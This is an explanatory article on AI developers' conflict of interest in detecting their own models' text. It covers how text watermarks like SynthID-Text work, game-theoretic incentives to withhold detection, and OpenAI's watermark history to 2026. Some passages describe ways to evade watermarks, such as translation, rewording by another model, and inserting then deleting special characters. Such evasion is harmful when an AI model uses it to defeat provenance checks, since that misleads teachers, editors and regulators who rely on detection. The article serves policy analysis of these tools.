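# Conflicts of interest when AI developers control the detection of their own models' output

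## Who can detect a model's output, and where the conflict of interest lies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text that readers often cannot tell from a person's. Teachers, editors, courts and regulators sometimes need to know whether a model wrote a given passage, and which one. The developer, the company that builds the model and serves it to users (legal texts say "provider"), is usually best placed to answer. It can plant a hidden signal in the model's output, it keeps the secret needed to find that signal, and it stores records of what users asked the model to do. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has also required developers to mark generated content so that machines can detect it. Developers have a conflict of interest because they also sell their models to people who may not want anyone to detect their use of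 them.

### Metadata, watermarks and logs

There are three ways to trace content to a particular model, and they differ in how much they depend on the developer.

Signed metadata is a note inside a file that records where the file came from, with a cryptographic signature that lets a reader check who issued it. The main open standard is Content Credentials, also called C2PA after the coalition that maintains it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that image files from its model Claude will carry such a note, which any C2PA-aware tool can read. Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), a screenshot, a resize or a change of file format can destroy it. Metadata also has to be stored in a file, so a paragraph copied from a chat window into an email carries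 none.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In text, it is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a detector with the right secret key can test for it. The pattern remains when the text is copied and pasted, and may survive some editing, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

A developer could also, in principle, log every text its model generates and search the logs whenever somebody submits a suspicious passage. Srinivasan (2024) notes in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that this search would have to match meaning as well as wording, because changing a few words defeats an exact match. The paper also notes that the developer would have to store all output indefinitely, which would reduce users' privacy. But logs can also include the request, the account and the user's later requests, which makes them far better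 evidence of misuse than a mark in a single text.

Anyone can read metadata once the developer has attached it. A text watermark, as developers now run it, requires the developer both to insert the mark and to detect it. Only the developer has access to its logs, unless it chooses to share them.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a remark about the day's weather breaks off after "cold and…". A model would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible, and either would serve the reader equally well. Without a watermark, an arbitrary random number determines which one is used.

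Watermarking software combines a key with the last few words to compute a number, which it uses to choose between, for example, "overcast" and "grey". The number looks random, but anyone with the same key and the same words can compute it again. After different words, the same key may lead to the other choice, so neither word becomes more common overall.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, the method that Google DeepMind built for Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's choice of words as a tournament. The software turns the key and the last four tokens into a seed, which it uses to give each candidate token a new score of 0 or 1 in each round. In the paper's three-round example, the software draws eight candidates, possibly with repeats, from the model's own probabilities, so a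 word that the model would never have used can't be among them. It then pairs them off, and the candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

To check a passage, the detector recomputes each token's scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. An average above a set threshold counts as a detection.

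A simplified case shows why this works and why it needs a fair amount of text. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, each score is as likely to be 0 as 1, and there is a single round between two candidates. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "grey" wins only when both draws come up "grey", which happens one time in four, so the higher-scoring word wins three times in four. Including the cases where both words score the same, the chosen word's average score is 0.625. In text written without the key, the words are unrelated to the scores, so the average is 0.5. Over 16 such choices, chance alone typically shifts the average by 0.125, as much as the watermark does, so the result provides very little evidence either way. Over 400 choices, chance typically shifts it by only 0.025, a fifth of the watermark's effect.

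Real text offers fewer free choices than that. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" fits, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. The same is true of much computer code. More rounds provide more evidence per word (Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30), but each round leaves less freedom in the choice of word, so later rounds add less evidence.

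This family of methods goes back to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who recounts in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he worked out a scheme while on leave at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out. The developer held the secret key then, as it does today. Search Engine Journal quotes a lecture in which Aaronson described a function "whose key is known only to OpenAI".

### What the key holder can do and outsiders cannot

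Detection requires only the text and the key. Aaronson stresses in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the detector doesn't need the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. The key holder can therefore check a passage with little computation, even if it turns up years later with no record of its origin. A person without the key cannot compute the scores and sees only a text in which "grey" and "overcast" appear about as often as usual.

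That person has to rely on forensic detection, which means judging from the content alone whether a machine wrote it. Companies such as Pangram sell software for this. Anthropic says that these services look for habits of phrasing, among other things, such as Claude-like models' frequent use of the word "quietly". Forensic detection has the advantage of needing no cooperation from any developer, but it depends on machine prose staying different from human prose, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that the difference may shrink as models improve. In a watermark detector, the threshold is supposed to fix the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content wrongly reported as marked. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that forensic detectors offer no such guarantee, although they also found that deployed watermarking methods often miss their advertised rate.

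A key holder, however, can detect only the watermarks made with its own key. Anthropic's key can help estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text, but it can't help with text from Gemini or ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic both use SynthID-Text, but with different keys, so Claude's detector should not be able to tell a watermarked Gemini essay from unmarked text. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, uses a different method, and *TextSeal2* (2026) lists another, TextSeal. To rule out every marked model, a teacher would have to try each developer's detector, and Srinivasan points out that even if every result were negative, the teacher could still worry that the right detector was not among them. The detectors have no shared interface. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking, and each one that watermarks uses its own scheme and keys (Nemecek,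 Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026).

A positive result does not show whether Claude composed the text or only translated or heavily edited a person's work, because Claude leaves its mark in all three cases.

Some of this dependence on the developer is a design choice. Nemecek and colleagues cite schemes that let anyone with a public key verify a mark but not forge one. The large developers have so far used secret keys for text detection, partly because a public detector could help people learn to remove or fake the mark.

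### Who wants detection, and who might prefer to do without

Teachers want to know whether a student wrote an essay, and editors want to know whether a contributor wrote an article. People whose voice or name has been faked want proof that the material is synthetic and, ideally, a lead on where it came from. Regulators want to know whether developers obey the law. Srinivasan's list of interested parties also includes courts, employers, agencies that collect public comments, and AI developers themselves. Training on other models' output can make a model worse, and detection would help developers filter that output from their training data.

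On the other side are users who hide their use of AI, such as students, freelancers who bill for original prose, and people who post fake reviews in bulk. Honest users also have reason to worry, because a detector may flag text they wrote themselves, or a mark may carry a stigma even where AI use is acceptable. The headline of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) makes the complaint about stigma.

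Developers risk losing such users. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) quotes a report on an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked text and a rival did not. Nemecek and colleagues note that when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, the business press found users who were cancelling subscriptions in protest. People may not do what they say in a survey or an online row, but a company has reason to take both seriously. Developers also risk blame, because every confirmed detection in a fraud or smear campaign attaches the developer's name to it. Not all customers have the same interests, though. Some businesses that build on Claude have their own marking duties under EU law, and Anthropic gives some of them access to its detector for that purpose.

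### The conflict of interest and the five decisions

A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when a private stake could interfere with a duty or public role, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before the court has a conflict of interest even if every ruling is fair. The case is usually moved to another judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether the shares influenced the rulings.

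A developer has a duty to make its model's output detectable. In practice, it is also the only party that can reliably say whether a passage carries its mark, a public role that no law gave it. This creates a conflict of interest, even if the developer acts in good faith, because it might lose users and damage its reputation through detection. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web and cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The risk is real, and a developer with no commercial stake might well make the same choice, but so might one that preferred fewer people checking. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart from the decision alone, and much of the evidence that would help them belongs to the developer.

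The developer controls five decisions, and a generous choice on one can come to nothing through a restrictive choice on another.

Developers under the same law have made different choices about whether to mark their models' text. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, which it says is because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, leave it unmarked by default elsewhere, and let business customers who use its API decide for themselves.

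Developers decide how strongly to watermark their models' text. SynthID-Text has one setting that leaves the quality of individual responses unchanged and another that makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers quality somewhat. A developer can also switch the watermark off wherever the model has little choice of words, as in code. Nemecek and colleagues found that no developer discloses the threshold for doing this or how much output it affects. A company can therefore truthfully say that it watermarks its text even if an unknown share of that text carries no usable signal.

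Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict who can use their text detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, media, fact-checkers and educational bodies. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Both companies let anyone check files for their Content Credentials, so the restriction applies to text, where outsiders have the least evidence to work with. Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the EU law but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

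So far, it is mostly developers who measure the accuracy of their own detectors. This matters because a developer typically uses one watermark key for everything, and accuracy can vary from key to key. Dao and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The false positive rate averaged over all keys is 1%, and a developer could honestly advertise that figure. But if the developer had drawn one of the bad keys, its detector would wrongly flag 10% of human texts. Finding this out requires access to a detector that uses the real key. Dao and colleagues had no such access to OpenAI's, so they rebuilt the detector from the company's technical report and tested it with their own keys. Their tests show how the method behaves, but not how OpenAI's own key does. Individuals face the same obstacle. Nemecek and colleagues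 expect that a person whose writing Anthropic's detector wrongly attributes to Claude will be able to contest the finding only through Anthropic's own tools.

A developer relies on its logs, and very little on watermarks, when it decides what misuse to report. If it finds a fraud ring among its users, it can publish the case, pass it to the police, or close the accounts and say nothing. Outsiders can compare the published cases with frauds that come to light elsewhere, but they can't count the cases that the developer saw and left out.

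## Economic reasoning about when a developer gains by withholding detection

Marking text requires engineering work, sometimes lowers the text's quality, and may drive users away. Much of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and regulators, most of whom pay the developer nothing. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that if users can move to a rival that doesn't mark its text, a developer may bear the costs without receiving the full social benefit. Economists call a benefit to outsiders a positive externality, and they expect companies to supply too little of it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI safety in general and argued that competition can make the shortfall worse.

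### Two firms and one watermark

Suppose two firms sell similar chatbots and earn 100 each. (The numbers here are illustrative.) If only one firm marks its text, it loses 15 to its rival as users who dislike the mark switch. If both mark, those users have fewer alternatives, and each firm loses only 3, to unmarked models from other suppliers. Each firm that marks its text also gains 5, for example through goodwill or cleaner training data.

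A firm that marks alone therefore earns 100 − 15 + 5 = 90, and its rival earns 115. If both mark, each earns 100 − 3 + 5 = 102.

| | Rival does not mark | Rival marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm does not mark** | Firm 100, rival 100 | Firm 115, rival 90 |
| **Firm marks** | Firm 90, rival 115 | Firm 102, rival 102 |

If the rival leaves its text unmarked, marking cuts the firm's earnings from 100 to 90. If the rival marks, the firm earns 102 by marking and 115 by not marking. Not marking pays better in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither firm marks and each earns 100, although each would earn 102 if both marked.

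Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, opens with a similar real case. A hockey player had told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would object if the league made helmets compulsory. Another player, shaken by a colleague's head injury, announced that he would start wearing one, but Schelling adds that viewers in Boston knew he hadn't. *Watermarking is a No-Go*, a column in the newsletter The Batch, predicted that some AI companies would likewise talk about developing watermarks and never use them.

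More trust between the two firms would not encourage them to mark their output. Askell and colleagues compare the expected payoffs of cooperating and not cooperating, given a probability *p* that the other side cooperates. With the numbers above, marking is worth 102*p* + 90(1 − *p*) and staying unmarked is worth 115*p* + 100(1 − *p*). Staying unmarked is worth 10 + 3*p* more, so the surer a firm is that its rival will mark, the more it can expect to gain by staying unmarked.

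Repeated dealings can help keep firms marking their output. Suppose the table shows yearly earnings, and each firm marks for as long as the other does. A firm that drops its mark gains 13 in the first year, then loses 2 in every later year because both firms then earn 100 instead of 102. Even if the firm values future earnings as highly as present ones, its total losses exceed the gain only in the eighth year. The rival also has to notice, and without the key it would struggle to tell whether a competitor had quietly weakened its watermark.

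What matters most is the size of the private benefit, which is 5 in the example:

- Below 3, the firms would be worse off even if both marked.
- Between 3 and 15, they are in the prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 15 and 18, a firm does best by marking if its rival doesn't and by staying unmarked if its rival does, so one of the two marks.
- Above 18, marking pays whatever the rival does. Even against a rival that marks, the firm earns 97 plus the benefit, which is then more than the 115 it would earn unmarked.

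The supply of unmarked models also matters. Schelling points out that if enough whaling ships ignore a catch limit, no number of restrained ships can make restraint worthwhile. Similarly, if unmarked models became good enough to take more than 5 from each firm when both mark, each firm would be left with less than 100, and the two would have no common interest in marking.

### What a mandate changes

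A law that makes both firms mark their output moves each from 100 to 102. A company can therefore refuse to be the only one marking and still welcome a law that binds everyone. Askell and colleagues give the comparable case of Microsoft, which called for facial recognition regulation that would oblige all companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks.

The law needs a penalty large enough to deter disobedience. A firm whose rival obeys can gain 13 by disobeying, so the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it has to exceed 13. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must be above 130, which is more than the firm earns. The law also has to apply to the rival. The Batch warned that developers in other countries would have an incentive to ignore a national mandate and keep selling unmarked text. A firm that obeys while its foreign competitor does not again earns 90 while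 the competitor earns 115.

The users who leave are mostly worried about detection. A student who hides AI use has little reason to mind a watermark that the teacher cannot test for. A firm can therefore obey a duty to mark and still keep most of the 15 by marking weakly or restricting its detector. Firms then face the same dilemma under the mandate, with "marks" in the table replaced by "lets outsiders check". To close this gap, a law must also set a standard for how well detection works and who can use it.

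### Marks that protect the developer and marks that expose its users

In *Position*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that text watermarks have spread slowly because of incentives more than technology. They name three barriers: competitive risk, the question of who should run the detector, and the difficulty of attributing a marked text to the right party. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in its *Findings* in July 2026.

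The paper compares text watermarks with model watermarks, which let a developer show that somebody has copied its model. Model watermarks suit the developer's interests because the developer chooses when to run the test, gains if it succeeds, and exposes a copier. A text watermark used against misuse exposes a paying customer, and the gain goes to a teacher or an editor. Liu and colleagues therefore see only a "modest" benefit for developers in text watermarks meant only to prevent misuse.

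The same text watermark can also serve the developer. A competitor may collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is known as distillation. Experiments that Liu and colleagues cite found that a model trained on watermarked text reproduces traces of the watermark in its own output. The original developer can then use its key to test the competitor's output. It can also use the key to keep its own model's text out of the training data for its next model. Liu and colleagues expect text watermarks to gain ground in narrow uses like these, or where users themselves control the provenance information. They also propose in-context watermarking, in which a teacher or conference organiser hides the marking instruction in a document, so the developer need not fear losing users by marking.

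Benefits like these could raise the 5 in the example above 15 or 18, and a developer would then mark its output without any law requiring it. But they would not give the developer a reason to let others check for the mark. A company can filter its training data and look for distillation with a private detector, and a public detector might help a distiller learn to strip the mark. Filtering training data is a partial exception, because each key detects only its owner's text. Developers that want to filter out all machine text therefore have some reason to give one another access to their detectors, though this would not give the teacher access.

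Liu and colleagues also present the case for mandates. Supporters compare watermarks to seat belts and argue that no single company has a strong financial reason to act, because the harms of misuse fall on so many people and are so hard to price. Liu and colleagues reply that regulation is slow and varies between countries, and that a universal watermark gives evaders a single target. They concede that developers may have motives to weaken their watermarks, but say this problem arises under regulation too. That seems right, and it is a reason to test watermarks after a mandate as well as before.

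### When a firm reports on itself

Developers also decide whether to disclose what they find in their logs, or a fault they discover in their own watermark. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, provide a model for such decisions. An authority examines people with probability *p*, and anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act pays a penalty *s*. A person who reports the act first pays a penalty *r* and avoids examination. People who care only about the average cost will report if

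*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the penalty is 100 and the chance of being caught is 40%, an offender who stays silent pays 40 on average, so they will report if the penalty for reporting is 40 or less. Kaplow and Shavell show that setting the penalty for reporting at exactly 40 deters as many people as before, while the authority saves the expense of examining those who come forward. The discount for reporting should be larger when detection is less likely, so with a 10% chance of being caught, it has to be 90 out of 100.

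Here, *r* is the developer's loss if it discloses a problem itself, and *s* is its loss if outsiders find the problem first. Both include bad press and lost customers as well as fines. These terms fit developers only loosely, because their users commit most of the misuse and disclosure can also earn praise.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority chooses *p*, but a developer that holds the key and the logs controls much of it. Suppose that *s* is 100, *r* is 30, and outsiders with access to a good detector would uncover 40% of problems. The developer reports, because reporting costs 30 and silence has an expected cost of 40. If it closes the detector and the chance of discovery falls to 10%, the expected cost of silence falls to 10, so the developer stops reporting and is 20 better off. More generally, a firm that can lower *p* at no cost will push it below *r*/*s*, where silence costs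 less than reporting. As *p* approaches zero, the firm reports only if reporting costs it nothing.

Heavier penalties, the usual remedy for a low chance of detection, can make up for infrequent checks only if the offender has little influence over the checks. In the example, raising *s* to 300 would bring the closed-detector firm back to the point of reporting, since 10% of 300 is 30. But each percentage point the firm takes off *p* would then save it 3 instead of 1, which triples its incentive to make detection even harder.

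A weak watermark lowers the expected penalty, as a closed detector does. Kaplow and Shavell allow for examinations that miss some offenders, which reduces the expected penalty in proportion to the share missed. If outsiders' tests miss half of the cases they examine, a 40% chance of examination carries the same expected penalty as a 20% chance with a test that misses none.

Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, extends this theory to offenders who spend money to avoid being caught. Self-reporting has an extra advantage in this case because people who report no longer need to pay for concealment. Developers have less incentive to report, since withholding a detector costs little and may even save money. Concealment would become expensive if the law penalised it directly. A regulator can easily see whether a company offers a detector,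 so it would almost certainly catch a company that offers none, but judging how well a detector works is much harder.

The theory also gives a reason to expect developers' published reports to be unrepresentative. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, finds that when some offenders are more likely to be caught than others, the best scheme does not induce all of them to report, though inducing those at high risk can often be worthwhile. For the cases in one company's logs, this suggests that the company will disclose those likely to come out anyway. It will also disclose cases that make it look vigilant, for which *r* is below zero. Cases that are both embarrassing and hard for outsiders to find are the least likely to be disclosed.

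### Google marked first

Google put a watermark in Gemini's text before any law required it to. This is consistent with the two-firm example, in which a company won't mark its text while the private benefit is smaller than the loss. There are reasons to think that Google's benefit and loss differ from other developers'.

In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) compare incentives across types of business. When people use a chatbot to write text that they publish elsewhere, its developer has little motive to produce evidence that they used it. They expect a company that owns both the model and the platform where the output appears, such as Meta or TikTok, to want watermarks because it wants to know how people use its technology. Google runs a search engine and a video site that receive large amounts of machine-made content, so its private benefit from watermarks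 may well be higher than that of a company that mainly sells a chatbot.

Google may also lose less by watermarking. The Batch argued that a company with a near-monopoly could watermark its output without losing much of its market. Google has strong competitors in chatbots, but many people use Gemini inside products they already rely on, and they may be slow to leave over an invisible watermark. One version of SynthID-Text also leaves the quality of individual responses unchanged, which removes another possible reason to leave.

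Motives outside the example could matter too. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall government regulation, and that people who work at companies care about the effects of their products. They assume that companies seek only profit to analyse a bad case, but say they don't find the assumption plausible.

Such explanations are easy to think of after the event, and a model with adjustable payoffs can fit almost any single company. OpenAI provides a somewhat better test because it faces different laws in different places. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark starts in Europe because of the AI Act. Elsewhere the company leaves marking off by default, as the example predicts for a developer whose private benefit is too small. OpenAI says it is also cautious because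 views about the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks are still developing. Both reasons could be at work, but doubts about the technology apply equally inside and outside Europe, so they cannot by themselves explain why the default differs.

Anthropic fits the prediction less well, because it marks text worldwide, and does so because it lacks a durable way to limit the mark by region. A company that expected to lose 15% of its earnings outside Europe would have had a strong reason to build one. Anthropic may have expected a much smaller loss, or it may have run out of time before the EU duty took effect.

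### If watermarks are worth little to the public

If detection has little public value, society loses little when a developer withholds it. *Watermarking considered overrated?*, a post on an online forum, makes roughly this argument. According to the post, readers usually want to know whether the supposed author stands behind a text, and a digital signature can show that. The post accepts that cheating on essays is a real loss, but points out that anyone with access to a model's weights, or to the probabilities it assigns to words, can get around the watermark. To prevent this, developers would have to withhold both from researchers, including some who do useful safety work, and the post argues that watermarking isn't worth that.

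A signature can't tell a teacher whether ChatGPT wrote an essay, because a student can validly sign one that it did write. The point about research access is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that keep their weights secret for commercial reasons give up less by marking their models' output, although they might have to share fewer word probabilities.

Some replies to the post defend watermarks by citing uses that need no public detector, such as filtering training data or spotting when a customer feeds output from one account into another to hide a larger scheme from the developer's monitoring. If these were the main benefits, the developer could keep the key to itself and the public would lose little. According to another reply, the public could also benefit from spam filters that look for the mark, because many spammers are unsophisticated and would not bother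 to remove it.

Susser and colleagues accept that watermarks are poor evidence about a single text, and propose using them to measure how much machine text is in circulation. They compare this to testing wastewater for a disease. Even a weak detector can produce a useful estimate. Suppose a detector flags 30% of marked essays and 1% of unmarked ones, and a university runs 10,000 essays through it and gets 1,000 flags. If *x* is the share of marked essays, then 0.30*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.10, so *x* is about 31%, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. The same detector would be bad at catching individuals, because it would miss about 2,200 marked essays and flag about 70 students whose essays carried no mark.

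The estimate depends on knowing the detector's error rates. If the detector really flagged 5% of unmarked essays, the same 1,000 flags would mean that about 20% were marked. A university would therefore need reliable error rates as well as access to the detector, and the developer is in the best position to supply both. Susser and colleagues think companies might resist disclosing overall figures less than labelling individual texts, but they expect developers of consumer chatbots to have little motive to volunteer either.

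Even a modest public benefit could justify marking, because much of what a firm would lose by marking its output is not lost to society. In the two-firm example, the rival gains the 15 that the firm loses. The public benefit would still have to outweigh the engineering expense, any loss of quality, restrictions on research, and the harm from false accusations, which could be large. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who learns that an essay is 68% likely to contain machine text and concludes with too much confidence that the student cheated. Where people would use a detector this way, withholding it may be right, even if the developer also profits from doing so.

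## Internal documents and public statements on OpenAI's text watermark, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI had a working text watermark for ChatGPT by about the middle of 2023, but didn't offer one to customers until about three years later, when it announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. Staff had been discussing the idea since about 2022. No other developer's decision about marking text is as well documented, because the Wall Street Journal saw internal papers while OpenAI was still deciding. Readers can therefore compare the staff's private discussions with the company's public reasons.

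### Aaronson's proposal and the 2023 classifier

Scott Aaronson worked out his watermarking scheme in 2022, during a two-year safety project at OpenAI. According to the technology news site The Decoder (2024), he said at the end of 2022 that OpenAI planned to present the work in more detail within months. OpenAI had not done so by August 2024.

OpenAI first gave teachers a different tool, a free classifier that it put online on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. In *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, O'Brien and Gecker (2023) described the launch as an attempt to curb the chatbot's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine". The classifier was a forensic detector, so it needed no mark or key.

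OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a language model trained to distinguish human-written from machine-written text. The training data consisted of pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by a language model. The machine texts came from other organisations' models as well as OpenAI's own. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the machine-written ones "likely AI-written". It gave the same label to 9% of the human-written ones, although OpenAI had set the threshold to keep false positives low.

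Those rates are too poor for checking homework. If a model wrote 20 out of 100 essays, the classifier would flag about five of them, along with about seven of the 80 that students wrote. A flag would be more likely to be wrong than right unless a model wrote more than about a quarter of all essays. Ordinary essays may have been easier to classify than the challenge set, but OpenAI warned users not to make the tool their main basis for a decision. The classifier was very unreliable on texts of fewer than 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and sometimes gave wrong answers with extremely high confidence.

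OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". It announced the withdrawal in an update to the original blog post, "with little fanfare", according to Times Higher Education. In the update, OpenAI said it was researching better ways to establish where text came from, but for audio and images it had committed to deploying tools that would let users recognise AI-generated content.

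If the Journal's sources had their dates right, the watermark was ready at about the time OpenAI withdrew the classifier. OpenAI had publicly released a detector that missed three in four machine-written texts, and it was now withholding one that insiders thought was far better. Commercial interest could explain the difference. The classifier looked for text from any company's model, so ChatGPT users could not avoid it by switching to a rival, whereas a watermark would expose only OpenAI's own customers. But the classifier's 9% false positive rate also gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to be slower to release another detector. The two tools did not come from rival groups within the company either, since Aaronson, who worked on the watermark, was one of the classifier's four listed authors.

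### What the Wall Street Journal reported

The Journal published its story in early August 2024, relying on internal documents and unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of these people said that releasing the watermark was "just a matter of pressing a button". The news site OODA Loop reproduces the opening of the article, which says that employees had "wavered" between OpenAI's stated commitment to transparency and their desire to attract and retain users.

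The papers included the results of two surveys from April 2023. One found wide public support for a detection tool. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if its text were watermarked.

According to The Decoder's retelling, OpenAI staff also discussed releasing the detector only to educators, or to outside companies that help schools find plagiarism and AI-written work. Either plan would have kept it from the general public while serving educators, the group most vocal in asking for it. OpenAI adopted neither at the time.

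In the last internal discussion the Journal describes, in early June 2024, participants decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives to the watermark. They also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, and thought that without one the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors". Staff therefore saw a risk to the company's reputation in doing nothing, as well as a risk of losing users by acting. The plan's goals for legislation are not public. OpenAI could have wanted a law that binds every developer, or no law at all.

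### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the leak by confirming the watermark's existence in an update to a May 2024 blog post. TechSpot quotes the new passage, in which the company said it had developed a text watermarking method "that we continue to consider as we research alternatives". A spokesperson also confirmed the Journal's report to TechCrunch and said that OpenAI was taking a "deliberate approach" because of the complexities involved and the likely effect on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI".

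The first of the updated post's three main reasons for caution was that people could easily evade the watermark. OpenAI said the watermark held up well against local changes such as paraphrasing but poorly against translation or rewording by another model. Users could also ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words, then delete the characters themselves. This works on any watermark that computes its numbers from the last few words, because the detector has different words to compute from once the characters are gone.

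These weaknesses make a watermark less useful against people who set out to defeat it, but they matter less for the many who would not bother. Hamamoto (2026), in a consultancy's blog post titled *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, cites a point from the benchmark paper *Mark My Words*: a student who is trying to skip homework is unlikely to translate the essay, rewrite it with a second model and add special characters. Switching to a chatbot without a watermark takes much less effort. Willison argued in August 2024 that anyone determined to cheat could already choose among several good unmarked models, so a company that marked its text would achieve little and put itself at a disadvantage. If he is right, the public-interest and commercial arguments against marking both depend on the existence of unmarked rivals, and evidence for one will usually support the other.

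The second reason was the risk of false accusations. OpenAI said the watermark had a low false positive rate, but that a detector applied to huge volumes of text would still make many mistakes. Times Higher Education reported in 2023 that the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin had run 65 million essays through its own AI detector in three months. If students had written all of those essays themselves, a detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000 would still have flagged 6,500 essays.

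This is a serious objection to letting a detector settle a disciplinary case. It is a weaker reason for withholding this detector, because schools were already checking essays in those numbers with forensic tools. If the watermark detector made fewer mistakes than those tools, holding it back may have led to more false accusations. OpenAI preferred to look into signed metadata for text, which it said would produce no false positives, though that research was at an early stage. Metadata would also help teachers little, since copying and pasting removes it.

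OpenAI's third reason was the risk of stigma. Tom's Guide's *Watch out, students! OpenAI is about to make it impossible for you* quotes the company's description of AI as a "useful writing tool for non-native English speakers", whom a watermark might single out unfairly. Critics of forensic detectors similarly complain that the software mistakes non-native writers' own prose for a machine's. OpenAI, however, was worried about correct detections, because a reader might treat someone who only used ChatGPT to fix the grammar like someone who had it write everything. The harm would be real, but the people harmed are also customers who might leave, so concern for them and concern for revenue lead to the same decision.

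### How much the user survey mattered

TechSpot wrote that the survey of ChatGPT users was likely the main reason for the watermark's delay, and The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was probably worried about its business model. Tom's Guide's headline suggested that a release could come any day.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either TechSpot's or The Decoder's. OpenAI asked its users what they would do if it watermarked text and a rival did not, which suggests it was worried about losing them to competitors. The survey results appeared in the documents on the debate, and employees reportedly weighed keeping users against transparency. It is reasonable to conclude that the survey influenced the debate. None of the reasons OpenAI gave publicly in August 2024 concerned lost users, so its public explanation was incomplete.

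It is unclear whether the survey decided the matter. Retellings of the Journal's account mention no document in which a senior manager explains why the watermark should wait. In June 2024 the staff agreed to look for alternatives, a decision that a researcher worried about non-native writers and a manager worried about subscriptions could both have supported. The company might have waited even if the survey had found no risk, because users could easily defeat the watermark.

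The account also depends on what the sources chose to hand over. People who leak documents usually want something to change, and a reporter then picks the most newsworthy parts. Other documents may discuss error rates at length, and an outsider cannot know how much of the discussion concerned users. OpenAI confirmed that the watermark existed and was still under consideration, but it did not confirm the motives of the people in those discussions.

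### The textGrain terms

For the next two years OpenAI concentrated on images and audio. Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that this was still OpenAI's focus in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would mark Claude's text. By then OpenAI had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking, and it said it was working to extend its measures to text in line with its commitments under the code. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that both companies were expected to apply their measures worldwide.

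OpenAI's announcement in October was more limited. Rijo and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, set out the terms, which differ by product and by place. (Codex is OpenAI's programming tool, and the API is the interface through which other businesses build its models into their own products.)

| Product | Terms announced on 5 October 2026 |
|---|---|
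| ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | On for eligible users on all plans, phased in over "the coming weeks" |
| ChatGPT and Codex elsewhere | Off by default |
| API, worldwide | Off unless the customer switches it on; available for select models from 5 October |
| OpenAI models sold through cloud partners | An option to follow within weeks |
| Detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations only, who apply and get a decision case by case |

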